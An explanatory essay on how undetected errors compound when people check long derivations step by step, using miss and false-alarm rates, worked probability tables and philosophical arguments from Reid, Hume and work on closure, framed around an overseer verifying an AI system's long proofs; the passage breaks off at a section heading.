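# How errors accumulate when people check long derivations step by step

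## What does it mean to check a derivation step by step?

A derivation is a sequence of steps leading from premises, which the reader accepts at the outset, to a conclusion. Each step adds a statement that rests on premises, earlier steps, or both. Mathematical proofs are the most familiar example. People check a derivation by taking the steps in order and deciding whether each one follows from what it rests on. They only have to judge one small inference at a time. But a reader who rarely errs on a single step may still err somewhere in several hundred, and one error can ruin the conclusion. This matters more in practice now that AI systems write long derivations and people have to decide whether to trust them.

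In *Of Reasoning* (1785), the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid described many-step reasoning as a process in which the first conclusion serves as a premise for the second, the second for the third, and so on to the last. Most of the difficulty of checking comes from this dependence of each conclusion on the one before it.

### Faulty steps, false statements and gaps

A step is faulty when it does not follow from the statements it relies on, even if its conclusion is true. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by striking out the two sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, but the step is faulty because striking out digits is not a valid operation on fractions. The same method applied to the threes in 13/39 gives 1/9, when the correct value is 1/3.

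Here, a derivation is sound if it has no faulty step, and a sound derivation with true premises has a true conclusion. Logicians usually use "sound" more strictly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are true. We apply the word only to the steps because the person checking them has already accepted the premises.

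An unsound derivation can still have a true conclusion, in research as well as in school arithmetic. The sociologist Christian Greiffenhagen drew on 95 interviews, nearly all with editors of mathematics journals, in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (2024). One interviewee had submitted a paper to *Inventiones Mathematicae*, a leading journal, and while reading the galley proofs found a serious mistake that the referee had missed. The author withdrew the paper, and two years later someone else proved the same result. A checker who finds a fault therefore learns that this derivation doesn't support its conclusion, but not that the conclusion is false.

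Written derivations also leave things out. Mathematicians omit routine steps because a proof with every detail would be too long for a reader to take in, and Andersen (2020), in *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, found from interviews about refereeing that they often do so on purpose. A gap is a place where the text passes from one statement to another without the steps in between. Hamami, in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*, works with a classification by the philosopher Don Fallis:

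- An author leaves an *enthymematic* gap by not writing down the full sequence of statements that the author has in mind.
- An author leaves an *untraversed* gap by never having tried to verify directly that each statement follows from earlier ones by basic inferences.
- An author leaves an *inferential* gap when the sequence the author has in mind is not a proof at all.

These kinds of gap can look alike on the page, since each may be written as "it follows that". Only an inferential gap always conceals a faulty step, and the checker has to fill in a gap to find out which kind it is. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees thought mistakes naturally take the form of gaps. In his or her description, the argument is clear before the gap and clearer after it, but the move between the two seems like a miracle to the referee. Because of gaps, a derivation with three hundred written steps may contain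 many more inferences that somebody has to get right.

### A derivation of 2 = 1

A well-known school puzzle shows how a single faulty step works. Let a and b be equal, nonzero numbers. Such numbers exist, so the premise is sound. In the derivation below, the last column gives each line's value when a and b are both 1.

| Line | Statement | How the line arises | With a = b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
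| 1 | a = b | premise | 1 = 1 |
| 2 | a² = ab | multiply both sides by a | 1 = 1 |
| 3 | a² − b² = ab − b² | subtract b² from both sides | 0 = 0 |
| 4 | (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b) | factor both sides | 2 × 0 = 1 × 0 |
| 5 | a + b = b | cancel a − b | 2 = 1 |
| 6 | 2b = b | replace a with b | 2 = 1 |
| 7 | 2 = 1 | divide both sides by b | 2 = 1 |

Five of the six steps are sound, and the error is in the cancellation. Cancelling a common factor means dividing both sides by it, which is valid only if the factor is not zero. For example, 2 × 0 = 1 × 0, but 2 does not equal 1. Here a − b is zero because the premise made a and b equal. The last two steps are sound even though their statements are false, because if a + b did equal b, then 2b would equal b, and dividing by b (which is not zero) would give 2 = 1.

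The cancellation is easy to accept because it applies a correct rule that most readers have used hundreds of times. It is wrong because of the premise, four lines higher, so a checker who only compares each line with the one above it will miss the error. This derivation has only seven lines, few enough to hold in mind at once. In *The Shape of Math To Come*, the number theorist Alex Kontorovich (2025) describes a similar hazard in his own field, where proofs run to scores of pages and combine many lemmas (auxiliary results). Each lemma holds only for a limited range of its parameters, and the ranges have to fit together at the end. One wrong minus sign in the middle can invalidate the main result.

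### Why one fault is enough

A wrong step in a derivation can invalidate the later steps that depend on it. In a table of three hundred city populations, by contrast, a wrong entry for Lisbon doesn't affect the entry for Oslo, so a table known to be 99 per cent accurate is still useful. Kontorovich makes a similar contrast, that a theorem whose proof is 99 per cent correct may have no proof at all, whereas a long poem can still be moving with one badly chosen word in it.

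A faulty step undermines only what depends on it. An error in line 5 of the puzzle leaves lines 1 to 4 true, and a long derivation may contain side results that play no part in the final conclusion. But an author can delete the steps that the conclusion does not need. The conclusion depends on every step that remains, so a fault in any of them removes the support that the derivation was supposed to give. Reid wrote that "one false step in a demonstration destroys the whole". He added that an argument with such a step was never a proof, even of a weaker kind.

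Reid contrasted demonstration with the way people establish ordinary matters of fact, such as the existence of Oliver Cromwell. Many separate arguments support such a fact, and he compared them to the thin filaments of a rope, which together bear a load that none could bear alone and still hold if one snaps. A derivation lacks this redundancy because each step is a link in a chain. Reid also held that the last conclusion in a chain of reasoning can have no more evidence than the weakest link. For a fallible checker, this is only an upper limit, since small chances of error at many links compound and make the whole chain less reliable than any one of them.

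### The checker's two errors

A checker is a person who reads a derivation to decide whether each step follows. Checkers can err by passing a faulty step or by objecting to a sound one.

Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993. The mathematician Nick Katz had attended a lecture course in which Wiles went through the argument, and he had not noticed anything wrong. Later, as a referee, Katz emailed Wiles question after question. Greiffenhagen recounts that Wiles answered them easily until one exposed a fundamental flaw. Repairing it took Wiles about a year of intense work with Richard Taylor, and the corrected proof dates from 1995. Katz missed the flaw when listening to lectures but helped to find it when refereeing, so the chance of missing an error depends on how a person checks as well as on who the person is.

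Checkers also sometimes object to sound steps, though this attracts less attention. A referee in Greiffenhagen's collection of reports found that a step he or she had doubted looked straightforward in the second round of review, and wrote, "I'm not sure why I objected to this proof before!"

Four rates describe errors in step-by-step checking. The step error rate, e, is the chance that a step is faulty before anyone checks it. The miss rate, m, is the chance that a checker passes a faulty step, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the chance that a checker objects to a sound one. Someone who has finished reading a derivation cares most about the residual error rate, r, which is the chance that a step the checker passed is faulty. It is easy to confuse r with m, but they can differ greatly. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 steps are faulty, and a checker catches 8 of them and raises no false alarms. The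 miss rate is 20 per cent, but the residual error rate is only about 0.2 per cent, because 2 of the 992 steps the checker passed are faulty.

The miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a checker who objected to everything would miss no errors but would be useless. Checkers also don't always reach a verdict. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees had spent several weeks on a paper with a colleague, and they did not believe it was correct but could not find a mistake in it. Anyone measuring error rates has to decide how to count such a case.

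### The overseer's position

Suppose an overseer, the person responsible for checking an AI system's work, accepts certain premises. The system presents several hundred steps leading from those premises to a conclusion the overseer finds surprising. The overseer can understand each step but could not have produced the whole derivation. They read all of it carefully and find no fault. How confident can they be that the conclusion is true?

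The overseer is in a harder position than a reader of the 2 = 1 puzzle. That reader already knows that 2 is not 1, so they know there is an error and keep looking until they find it. The overseer's conclusion is surprising but not absurd, so it may be a discovery or the result of cancelling a zero. An overseer who had an independent way to tell would hardly need the derivation.

On Reid's account of reasoning, the overseer's task looks manageable because it requires only a common ability. He thought that any mature person who clearly grasps a step's premises and conclusion can see whether the step follows. He thought it took more ability to grasp a whole combination of steps at once, and he called only the invention of the proof genius. More recent writers question whether checking a proof is easier than inventing it. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, whom Greiffenhagen quotes, argued that finding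 a mistake in an ordinary proof can take as much insight and luck as finding the proof. Kontorovich doubts that verifying a paper at the research frontier is necessarily much easier than writing it.

The disagreement is partly about how complete the written argument is. Reid was describing reasoning that leaves nothing for the reader to supply, while Lakatos and Kontorovich had in mind proofs as mathematicians write them, with gaps. An overseer could insist that the AI system fill every gap, which would make each step easier to judge but add many more steps.

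Kontorovich imagines a version of the problem with many derivations, in which an AI system writes 100 research papers a day and 99 of them are entirely correct. He would not rely on the system, because he would have to read all 100 papers to find the flawed one and might still miss a subtle error.

De Toffoli (2021), in *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, observes that much work in the philosophy of mathematics ignores mistakes in reasoning. It assumes that being justified in believing the axioms and accepting a logic is enough to justify believing the theorems that follow. She calls an argument that looks like a proof to the relevant experts a "simil-proof". Some simil-proofs are not proofs, and the experts cannot always tell which. An overseer who has read a derivation to the end and found no fault has an argument of this kind, which one reader has approved.

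### Why mathematics and software supply the evidence

Estimating how reliable a checker's approval is requires long texts whose parts depend on each other, expert readers who tried to find the faults, and a later record of the faults they missed. Mathematics has all three. A trained reader can in principle replicate a paper's reasoning from the page alone, and records of missed errors go back at least to 1935, when Maurice Lecat catalogued 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians. The record is incomplete because mistakes tend to surface when someone tries to use a result, so a mistake in a paper that nobody uses can go unnoticed indefinitely. Referees also don't usually read line by line. Many told Greiffenhagen that they check the places where they expect trouble and take plausible passages on trust, so a published error may be in a step that no referee examined.

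Software provides a second body of evidence. Later parts of a program use what earlier parts compute, programmers commonly read each other's changes before adding them to a shared code base (code review), and running the program often reveals defects that reviewers missed. Programs and proofs are similar enough that one tool can check both. Lean, a program that Leonardo de Moura originally developed to certify that code is free of bugs, can also certify mathematical proofs by checking every step down to the axioms. But a defect in a program may break one feature and leave the others working, so software falls somewhere between a derivation and a list of independent claims.

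## How fast do small miss rates compound?

A checker can miss an error only in a step that contains one, so the damage depends on the step error rate, e, as well as the miss rate, m. Over a long derivation, missed errors compound at a rate very nearly equal to the product em.

### The chance that a passed step is faulty

A step can get past a checker in two ways. It may be faulty and the checker misses the fault, which has probability em. Or it may be sound and the checker raises no false alarm, which has probability (1 − e)(1 − f), where f is the false-alarm rate. The residual error rate, r, is the share of faulty steps among all the steps that pass:

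r = em / (em + (1 − e)(1 − f))

This applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Here the evidence is the checker's approval, which changes the chance of a fault from e to r.

For the earlier example, with e at 1 per cent, m at 20 per cent and no false alarms, the formula again gives an r of about 0.2 per cent. When faults and false alarms are both rare, the denominator is close to 1 and r is almost exactly em. Halving the author's error rate then helps the reader as much as halving the checker's miss rate. If the author is careful, even a checker who misses half of all faults may be good enough. When one step in 10,000 is faulty to begin with, such a checker leaves r at only 0.005 per cent.

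### From one step to a thousand

We assume for now that every step has the same rates and that errors at different steps are independent. The chance that all n passed steps are sound is then (1 − r)ⁿ. For small r, this is about exp(−nr), where exp(x) is 2.718… raised to the power x. The expected number of faults remaining after the check is nr.

The table shows the resulting confidence when e is 1 per cent and f is zero. An unchecked derivation is equivalent to one whose checker misses every error.

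| Steps | Unchecked | m = 20% | m = 5% | m = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 82% | 95% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 36% | 78% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 13% | 60% | 90% |

Kontorovich gives the bottom figure in the unchecked column as an AI system's chance of completing a 1,000-step argument if it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time. Viteri and DeDeo, in *Epistemic Phase Transitions* (2020), note that even with an error rate of 0.1 per cent, a proof of more than 700 steps is more likely to have failed than not, and they trace the argument back to David Hume. A checker with a 20 per cent miss rate raises the chance of success at 1,000 steps from one in 23,000 to about one in eight, which is still too low to be a good reason to believe the conclusion.

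Counting whole derivations gives the same answer. Of 1,000 derivations of 100 steps each, about 366 are sound, and all of those pass because the checker raises no false alarms. The other 634 contain at least one fault, and about 82 of them also pass. So about 448 derivations pass, and just under 82 per cent of those (366/448) are sound.

Such a checker would pass only about 3 in 10,000 derivations of 1,000 steps at the first reading, because it would catch a fault in nearly all of them. In practice, the author would repair the steps that drew objections. If every repair is sound, each step remains faulty with probability em, and the confidence at 1,000 steps is 14 per cent instead of 13. Repairs make little difference because they don't remove the faults that the checker missed.

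The miss rate also limits how long a derivation can be before confidence drops below a chosen level. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) works out the equivalent limit for AI systems carrying out long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and no error gets corrected, the chance of success falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where ln is the natural logarithm. Replacing p with 1 − r gives the limit for a checked derivation. In the running example, confidence stays above 95 per cent for only about 25 steps and above 50 per cent for about 343. Without the checker, those lengths would be 5 and 69. A checker that misses one fault in five therefore allows a derivation about five times as long for the same confidence, and in general the factor is about 1/m.

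Sinha and colleagues stress the formula's encouraging implication that, when p is already high, a small further increase makes much longer derivations feasible. Raising p from 99 to 99.9 per cent looks minor on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible derivation ten times longer.

The same calculation gives the miss rate needed for a chosen level of confidence. For 95 per cent confidence that 1,000 steps contain no missed faults, the rate of missed faults per step (r) has to be about 0.005 per cent. If 1 per cent of the author's steps are faulty (e), the checker's miss rate (m) can be at most about 0.5 per cent, or one fault in 200. The limit rises to about 1 per cent for 500 steps and 5 per cent for 100. If the checker can't get the miss rate below 20 per cent, the author can make only about one faulty step in 3,900 to reach the same confidence over 1,000 steps.

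A miss rate of 0.5 per cent would also be hard to demonstrate. A checker who misses 2 or 3 per cent of faults could find all of 100 known faults by luck. To rule out a miss rate above 0.5 per cent with the usual 95 per cent confidence, a checker would have to find about 600 known faults in a row.

### False alarms compound too

False alarms have almost no effect on r, but they reduce the number of sound derivations that pass the check. Raising f from zero to 1 per cent in the running example moves r only from 0.202 to 0.204 per cent. But at f = 1 per cent, a sound derivation of 100 steps passes only 37 per cent of the time, because the checker has to avoid a false alarm at every step. At 1,000 steps the figure is 0.004 per cent, the same as the chance that an unchecked derivation of that length is sound when e is 1 per cent.

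At these rates, checking 1,000 steps would produce about eight objections to faulty steps and ten to sound ones. A checker who keeps finding that objections were mistaken may start to withdraw them too readily, so a high false-objection rate f can indirectly raise the miss rate m. Suppose the checker withdraws one in ten of the correct objections. The effective miss rate then rises from 20 to 28 per cent, and confidence in a 100-step derivation drops from 82 to 75 per cent.

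*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) applies the same two rates, the false-alarm rate f and the miss rate m, to AI models that check formal proofs. The models had to declare a proof correct or name its first faulty line. If the first faulty line is line j, a model succeeds with probability (1 − f)^(j−1) × (1 − m), because it has to accept every earlier line and then catch the faulty one. On a correct proof of N lines, it succeeds with probability (1 − f)^N. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, a model would therefore have a 94 per cent chance of accepting a correct 60-line proof.

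Accuracy held up better on longer proofs than steady compounding might suggest. For the ten strongest models, it declined only gently up to about fifty lines. But this is a weak test of compounding, because a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would lower accuracy by only five percentage points over fifty lines, and there were too few longer proofs to show so small a drop clearly. On a harder set, with proofs running to hundreds of lines and more deeply nested assumptions, even the strongest models struggled. Some weaker models raised too many false alarms to be useful as checkers on proofs of any length. DeepSeek-V3, for example, rejected 291 of 300 proofs, many of which were correct.

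### Hard steps and easy steps

Real steps are not all alike. Some are routine algebra, which authors rarely get wrong and checkers rarely misjudge. Others are subtle, and authors and checkers both tend to go wrong on them. Suppose a 100-step derivation has 90 easy steps and 10 hard ones, and there are no false alarms:

| | Number | e | m | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy steps | 90 | 0.1% | 5% | 0.005% |
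| Hard steps | 10 | 9.1% | 60% | 5.7% |
| Average over steps | | 1% | 10.5% | |

Multiplying the chances for the two groups gives the correct confidence, 56 per cent, and nearly all of the doubt comes from the ten hard steps. Putting only the averages, e = 1 per cent and m = 10.5 per cent, into the formula would give 90 per cent.

The averages mislead because r depends on the product of e and m at each step, and the average of a product is not the product of the averages. The difference is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

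average of em = (average e × average m) + covariance of e and m

Here the product of the averages is 0.105 per cent and the covariance adds 0.446 percentage points, for a total of 0.55 per cent. The expected number of undetected faults in the derivation is therefore about five times the number calculated from the averages alone.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, give the general version for faults in programs. Each possible fault has its own probability of being present and its own probability of escaping a given search. The expected number of faults left after the search is the expected number before it multiplied by an average miss rate, weighted by how likely each fault is to be present. In the table, 91 per cent of the expected faults are in hard steps, so this weighted miss rate is 55 per cent,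 not 10.5 per cent. Using 55 per cent in the formula gives a confidence of 57 per cent, close to the exact answer.

If an experimenter planted faults evenly across all 100 steps, the checker would miss about a tenth of them, but the same checker would miss more than half of the faults the author made. A fair measurement of m therefore needs faults that resemble the author's own, planted where the author tends to make them.

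The covariance can also be negative. If the two miss rates in the table are swapped, the checker rushes through the easy steps and misses 60 per cent of their faults, but takes great care over the hard ones and misses only 5 per cent. Its average miss rate over all steps is 54.5 per cent. Calculating from the averages gives a confidence of 58 per cent, but the true figure is 90 per cent. Confidence therefore depends on whether the checker can tell which steps are hard.

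*LEAD* (2026), a study of AI models on long puzzle-like tasks, found that a model that was consistently wrong on even one step had almost no chance of completing the task, however competent it was on the rest. Similarly, if one step in a derivation has a 50 per cent chance of being faulty and the checker cannot judge it at all, the checker's confidence in the whole derivation cannot exceed 50 per cent.

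### A faulty derivation may still have a true conclusion

All of these percentages concern soundness. A reader who mainly wants to know whether the conclusion is true has to add the cases in which the derivation is faulty but its conclusion happens to be right. If the premises are true,

P(true) = P(sound) + P(unsound) × P(true given unsound)

In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argue that a scientific risk assessment gives the probability of a hazard only on the assumption that the assessment's main argument is correct, so we also have to consider how likely that argument is to be wrong.

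The last term can change the answer a great deal. The 1,000-step derivation has a 13 per cent chance of being sound. If 90 per cent of unsound derivations of this kind have true conclusions, its conclusion is 91 per cent likely to be true. That falls to 57 per cent if half of them do, and to 18 per cent if only 5 per cent do. In the first case, most of the reader's confidence comes from the chance that the derivation is unsound but its conclusion is true.

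In published mathematics, most wrong proofs seem to have true conclusions. Gwern's essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects anecdotes about mistaken proofs and concludes that the theorems usually survive. In one, Ralph Boas, who edited the journal *Mathematical Reviews*, reportedly said that most of the new results in the papers reviewed were true but that perhaps half of the proofs were wrong. If "most" means 90 per cent, then 80 per cent of the wrong proofs had true conclusions. The exact number is unreliable because the recollection is second-hand. It also describes mathematicians, who choose what to prove partly by a trained sense of what is likely to be true. An overseer can't assume that an AI system's surprising conclusions have the same advantage.

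A surprising conclusion is also evidence that the derivation contains an error. In the 2 = 1 puzzle, a reader could pass every line and still know for certain that one of them is faulty. Milder surprises are weaker evidence of the same kind. Of the 448 derivations that passed, 366 were sound and 82 were not. If half of the unsound ones have false conclusions, 407 of the conclusions are true and 41 are false. If false conclusions also look as strange as the one in front of the overseer ten times as often as true conclusions do, the odds that this conclusion is true fall from 407:41 to 407:410, or about even. This surprise alone lowers the chance that the derivation is sound from 82 per cent to about 45 per cent.

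### Does multiplying many probabilities give artificially low answers?

Some readers will distrust any argument that multiplies many probabilities to reach a tiny number. The Alignment Forum's page *Multiple stage fallacy* describes a well-known failure of this method. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50 per cent chance at each, which multiplies to less than 2 per cent. By late March, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures for the remaining two implied at most a 25 per cent chance of the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 75 per cent.

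The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that people who multiply the probabilities of stages tend to forget that each probability should assume success at all the earlier stages, overlook other routes to the outcome, and avoid values near 0 or 1. If people never give a stage 99 per cent, a long enough list of stages will make anything look unlikely. Jeff Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) after Yudkowsky used one of his posts as a bad example. Kaufman pointed out that his own estimates were conditional on the earlier stages. He added that businesses routinely use the method to predict what share of people will complete the steps to a purchase, and that the predictions do pretty well.

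An overseer who estimates r by feel may choose probabilities that are too timid. Someone reluctant to claim more than 95 per cent for any step would give a 100-step derivation a 0.6 per cent chance of being sound. Even slight pessimism matters, as the forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* observes about long lists of events in general. If r is really 0.1 per cent and the overseer puts it at 0.2, their confidence in a 1,000-step derivation will be 14 per cent instead of 37. The remedy is to estimate e and m by counting faults. Small errors in those counts will still change the answer considerably, so the result for a long derivation should usually be given as a wide range.

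Dividing a derivation into smaller steps does not by itself make it less credible. Let n be the number of steps and r the chance of an undetected fault in each. If someone rewrites 100 steps as 1,000 smaller ones and the total risk stays the same, r falls by a factor of ten and nr does not change. Multiplying an r measured on large steps by a count of small ones would overstate the risk. Asking an AI system to fill in every gap helps only if r falls by a larger factor than n grows.

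A single fault makes a derivation unsound, even if another argument establishes the same conclusion. The possibility that such an argument exists belongs in P(true given unsound), because the conclusion would still be true.

#### Which rates have to be conditional

The chance that a passed derivation is sound equals the chance that step 1 is sound, times the chance that step 2 is sound given that step 1 is, and so on to the last step. Each of these probabilities must also be conditional on the checker having passed the whole derivation. This product is correct even when the steps depend on each other. The simpler formula (1 − r)ⁿ makes the questionable assumption that every factor equals 1 − r.

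The error rate e in the calculation should be the rate when every earlier step is correct, because earlier mistakes can lead to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave AI models a dictionary of words with number values and had them keep a running total as new words came in. When the researchers planted errors in a model's earlier answers, it made more errors later on, though models that reasoned at length before answering did not have this problem. A derivation is unsound from its first error, so these later errors don't change whether it is sound, but they make an average over whole runs too high to use as e. Even when every earlier step is correct, the error rate isn't necessarily constant. The models were still less accurate at the hundredth turn than at the start when all of their previous answers had been made correct.

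*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI systems on long tasks, treats the assumption that errors compound independently as a useful baseline, not a confirmed law. It reports that tasks tend to either turn out fine or go badly wrong, and that there is no reliable way yet to predict which.

#### When dependence helps and when it hurts

If faults cluster in certain derivations, more of the others are free of faults. Reliability engineers have a similar general result for a series system, which works only if all its parts work. *Lecture 12*, by Huseby and Dahl, states it for parts that are "associated", which roughly means that when some do well the others tend to do well too. The chance that all the parts survive is then at least the product of their separate chances. Suppose half of all authors have a step error rate of 0.1 per cent and the other half 1.9 per cent. The average is still 1 per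 cent, but an unchecked 100-step derivation by an unknown author is sound 53 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent if every author had the average rate.

A derivation is less likely to be sound if faulty steps are spread more evenly than they would be if they were independent. If every block of 100 steps contained exactly one faulty step, the average would still be 1 per cent, but no 100-step derivation would be sound.

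A check complicates the estimate because a lack of objections is evidence about whether the derivation is correct. The next table shows how confident we can be in a derivation that passed its first reading. In every row, e averages 1 per cent, m averages 20 per cent and f is zero.

| What varies between derivations | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82% | 13% |
| The author: e is 0.1% for half, 1.9% for half | 92% | 82% |
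| The checker: m is 0% for half, 40% for half | 80% | 3.5% |

When authors vary, the overseer can infer from a clean reading that the author is careful, because a careless one would almost never get through 1,000 steps without an objection. When checkers vary (or one checker is alert on some days and tired on others), a clean reading is a bad sign. At an error rate of 1 per cent, an alert checker would almost certainly have objected to something in 1,000 steps, so a clean reading suggests that the checker wasn't paying attention. The residual error rate after such a reading is nearly 0.4 per cent, about double the figure in the top row. This does not contradict Huseby and Dahl's result, which compares the whole with the separate chances of its parts, because here the clean reading has made those separate chances worse.

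An overseer who reads 1,000 steps and finds nothing wrong cannot tell from that alone which of the two positions they are in. They would need outside evidence about the author's error rate, or a few known errors planted among the steps to test whether the checker catches them. They would also need to know whether the derivation passed at the first attempt. If the author repaired every step that drew an objection, and the overseer never learned how many there were, the 82 per cent in the middle row would fall to about 42 per cent.

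## Can a checker accept the premises and every step and still doubt the conclusion?

An overseer who accepts the premises of a derivation and passes all 1,000 steps still has reason to doubt the conclusion, because even a small chance of error in each check compounds over that many steps. The doubt seems illogical, since accepting the premises and every step commits the overseer to the conclusion. Much of the philosophical discussion of this conflict concerns the difference between a step and somebody's judgement of it. True premises and sound steps guarantee a true conclusion, but an overseer can approve a step that is unsound.

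### Hume's argument

Hume, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), grants that the rules of the demonstrative sciences are "certain and infallible", but argues that people applying the rules are fallible and sometimes depart from them. He therefore asks reasoners to add to each judgement a second one about their own reliability, based on how often their understanding has been right and how often wrong. They can then claim only a probability that a demonstration is correct, which depends on their record and on how simple or intricate the question is.

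One of Hume's examples is a merchant's accounts. Nobody claims to be certain of the total of a very long column of figures. If we shorten the column one number at a time until only two are left, there is no point at which a probable total becomes certain, so Hume concludes that even the sum of two numbers is only probable. He adds that if each single addition were certain, the whole total would be certain too. A tiny doubt about each addition can therefore add up to a serious doubt about the total of a long column.

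Hume then adds that a person's estimate of their own reliability is also a judgement by fallible faculties, so it needs a correction, and that correction needs another, without end. He claims that each correction reduces the original confidence until none remains. He did not expect anyone to live by this result. Nature makes people judge just as it makes them breathe, he writes, and the later corrections are too strained and unnatural to have much effect on belief. De Pierris, in *Hume and Descartes on Skepticism with Regard to Demonstrative Reasoning*, observes that commentators have concentrated on this regress, but argues that it is only a corollary of the more interesting preceding argument about deduction.

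The regress has at least two faults. Schechter, in *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure*, points out that we have no reason to think our confidence is more likely to be too high than too low, so correcting it need not lower it. If an overseer is 90 per cent confident in a derivation and then decides that the right figure is equally likely to be 85 or 95, the average is still 90. Hume's arithmetic is also wrong, because endless reductions need not add up to a total loss. If the first correction removes 1 per cent of the confidence, the next half a per cent, the next a quarter and so on, about 98 per cent of it remains.

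Neither fault affects the opening argument about demonstration. Someone who treats a proof as certain is 100 per cent confident in it. If that confidence is wrong, it can only be too high, and their past mistakes are evidence that it is.

Hume also describes reviews that raise confidence. A mathematician trusts a new proof more each time he goes over it, more again when his friends approve, and most of all when the learned world accepts it. These reviews provide new evidence about the proof, whereas in the regress the reasoner only reconsiders their own reliability. In *Reliability of mathematical inference*, Avigad (2019) considers how mathematics supports such reviews.

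In *Fidelity in Mathematical Discourse*, Davis (1972) concluded that deriving a theorem or verifying a proof has "only probabilistic validity", whether a person or a machine does it. Davis opened with a complaint by the logician Gottlob Frege that even mathematicians confuse the grounds of a proof with the mental or physical conditions for giving it. Frege's distinction is sound, but people can learn what the grounds are only by reading or computing, and either can go wrong. Davis also thought that a new type of mathematics might develop, with derivations so long that the chance of error would be an integral feature of the subject.

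Davis wrote that people and machines have error rates of roughly the same order of magnitude "when compared with cosmic probabilities". That comparison is too coarse for an overseer, because even a modest difference in error rates matters a great deal over 1,000 steps.

### Closure, lotteries and prefaces

The doubting overseer seems to break a rule that philosophers of knowledge call closure. In Schechter's version, if someone competently deduces q from justified beliefs, while remaining justified in holding them, then their belief in q is justified too. This fits the common view that deduction is always a legitimate way to extend one's beliefs. If closure had no exceptions, the length of a competent deduction would make no difference to whether its conclusion is justified.

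The lottery is one of two well-known puzzles that count against closure when there are many premises. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, a person can reasonably believe of any given ticket that it will lose, because its chance of losing is 99.9 per cent. But they can't reasonably believe that every ticket will lose, since they know one will win. Some philosophers reply that a statistic alone never justifies the belief that a particular ticket will lose.

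That reply doesn't help with the preface paradox, which D. C. Makinson published in 1965. An author stands by every claim in a book but admits in the preface that some of them are probably wrong. Schechter's version replaces the book with a large, mixed collection of a person's ordinary beliefs. The person is justified in each belief but knows they are sometimes mistaken, so they should think the collection probably contains an error.

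In both puzzles, small risks in separate premises add up. *In Defence of Single-Premise Closure* gives the example of 20 independent claims, each with a 5 per cent chance of being false. The chance that all 20 are true is about 36 per cent. Risk can't add up this way with one premise. If p entails q, then q is true whenever p is, so q is at least as probable as p. Philosophers have therefore often regarded closure as safe for single-premise deductions.

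### A long deduction from one premise

Lasonen-Aarnio (2008), in *Single Premise Deduction and Risk*, argues that deduction from a single premise carries its own risk because the reasoner may make a mistake while deducing. She calls this deductive risk.

In her example, an applicant to a basketball team believes that in a week they will be about 175.9 cm tall, and infers that their height will then be between 175 and 176 cm. A hormone has a 10 per cent chance of making them grow by at least a centimetre before then, so the premise has a 90 per cent chance of being true. Their reasoning also has a 10 per cent chance of going wrong and leading them to a different interval. Suppose that knowledge requires being right in at least 90 per cent of the situations that could easily have arisen. The premise and the deduction each just meet that standard, but both go right in only 81 per cent of situations,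 and in at least 18 per cent the applicant ends up with a false belief. On this view, they know the premise and deduce the conclusion competently, but don't know the conclusion.

Lasonen-Aarnio also considers a long chain of deductions that starts from a mathematical truth, which has no chance of being false. Each step has a slight chance of failure, so over enough steps a failure somewhere becomes likely. A reasoner who finishes without one was lucky to reach a true belief, and Lasonen-Aarnio argues that this kind of luck is incompatible with knowledge.

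Schechter makes a similar argument about justification, where the relevant risk is how likely the thinker should consider a mistake to be, not the objective chance of one. Suppose a thinker starts from one justified premise and correctly makes a very long series of simple deductions, with no other evidence for the conclusion. Because they know they sometimes slip, they should think they have probably made a mistake somewhere, and it would be irresponsible to believe the conclusion. But if closure held at every step, they would be justified in believing it. So closure must fail at some step, even though the thinker performed that step correctly.

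For example, suppose that a belief is justified as long as the thinker's reasonable confidence in it is at least 90 per cent, and that each deduction multiplies that confidence by 0.999. Starting from certainty, confidence is 90.03 per cent after 105 steps and 89.94 per cent after 106. The 106th step is as easy as the others, but it leads from a justified belief to an unjustified one. The same thing would happen with any other threshold below 100 per cent, but at a different step.

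An exception for thinkers who have reason to believe that a deduction went wrong would not save closure. It handles simpler cases, such as when the world's twenty best logicians tell a thinker that a rule the thinker uses is invalid, but in a long chain the thinker has no reason to suspect any particular step.

Lasonen-Aarnio rejects the objection that a long chain is really a preface paradox, in which each acceptance of "this step follows" adds a premise. The reason goes back to Lewis Carroll. If a reader needed "p entails q" as an extra premise before inferring q from p, they would need another premise to make that inference, and so on without end. For an overseer, both descriptions lead to the same doubt.

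Standard probability theory can't easily express this doubt because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. A person whose confidence obeyed it perfectly would never be unsure whether a step follows. Real readers are unsure, and they can estimate how often judgements like theirs are right.

### Replies in defence of closure

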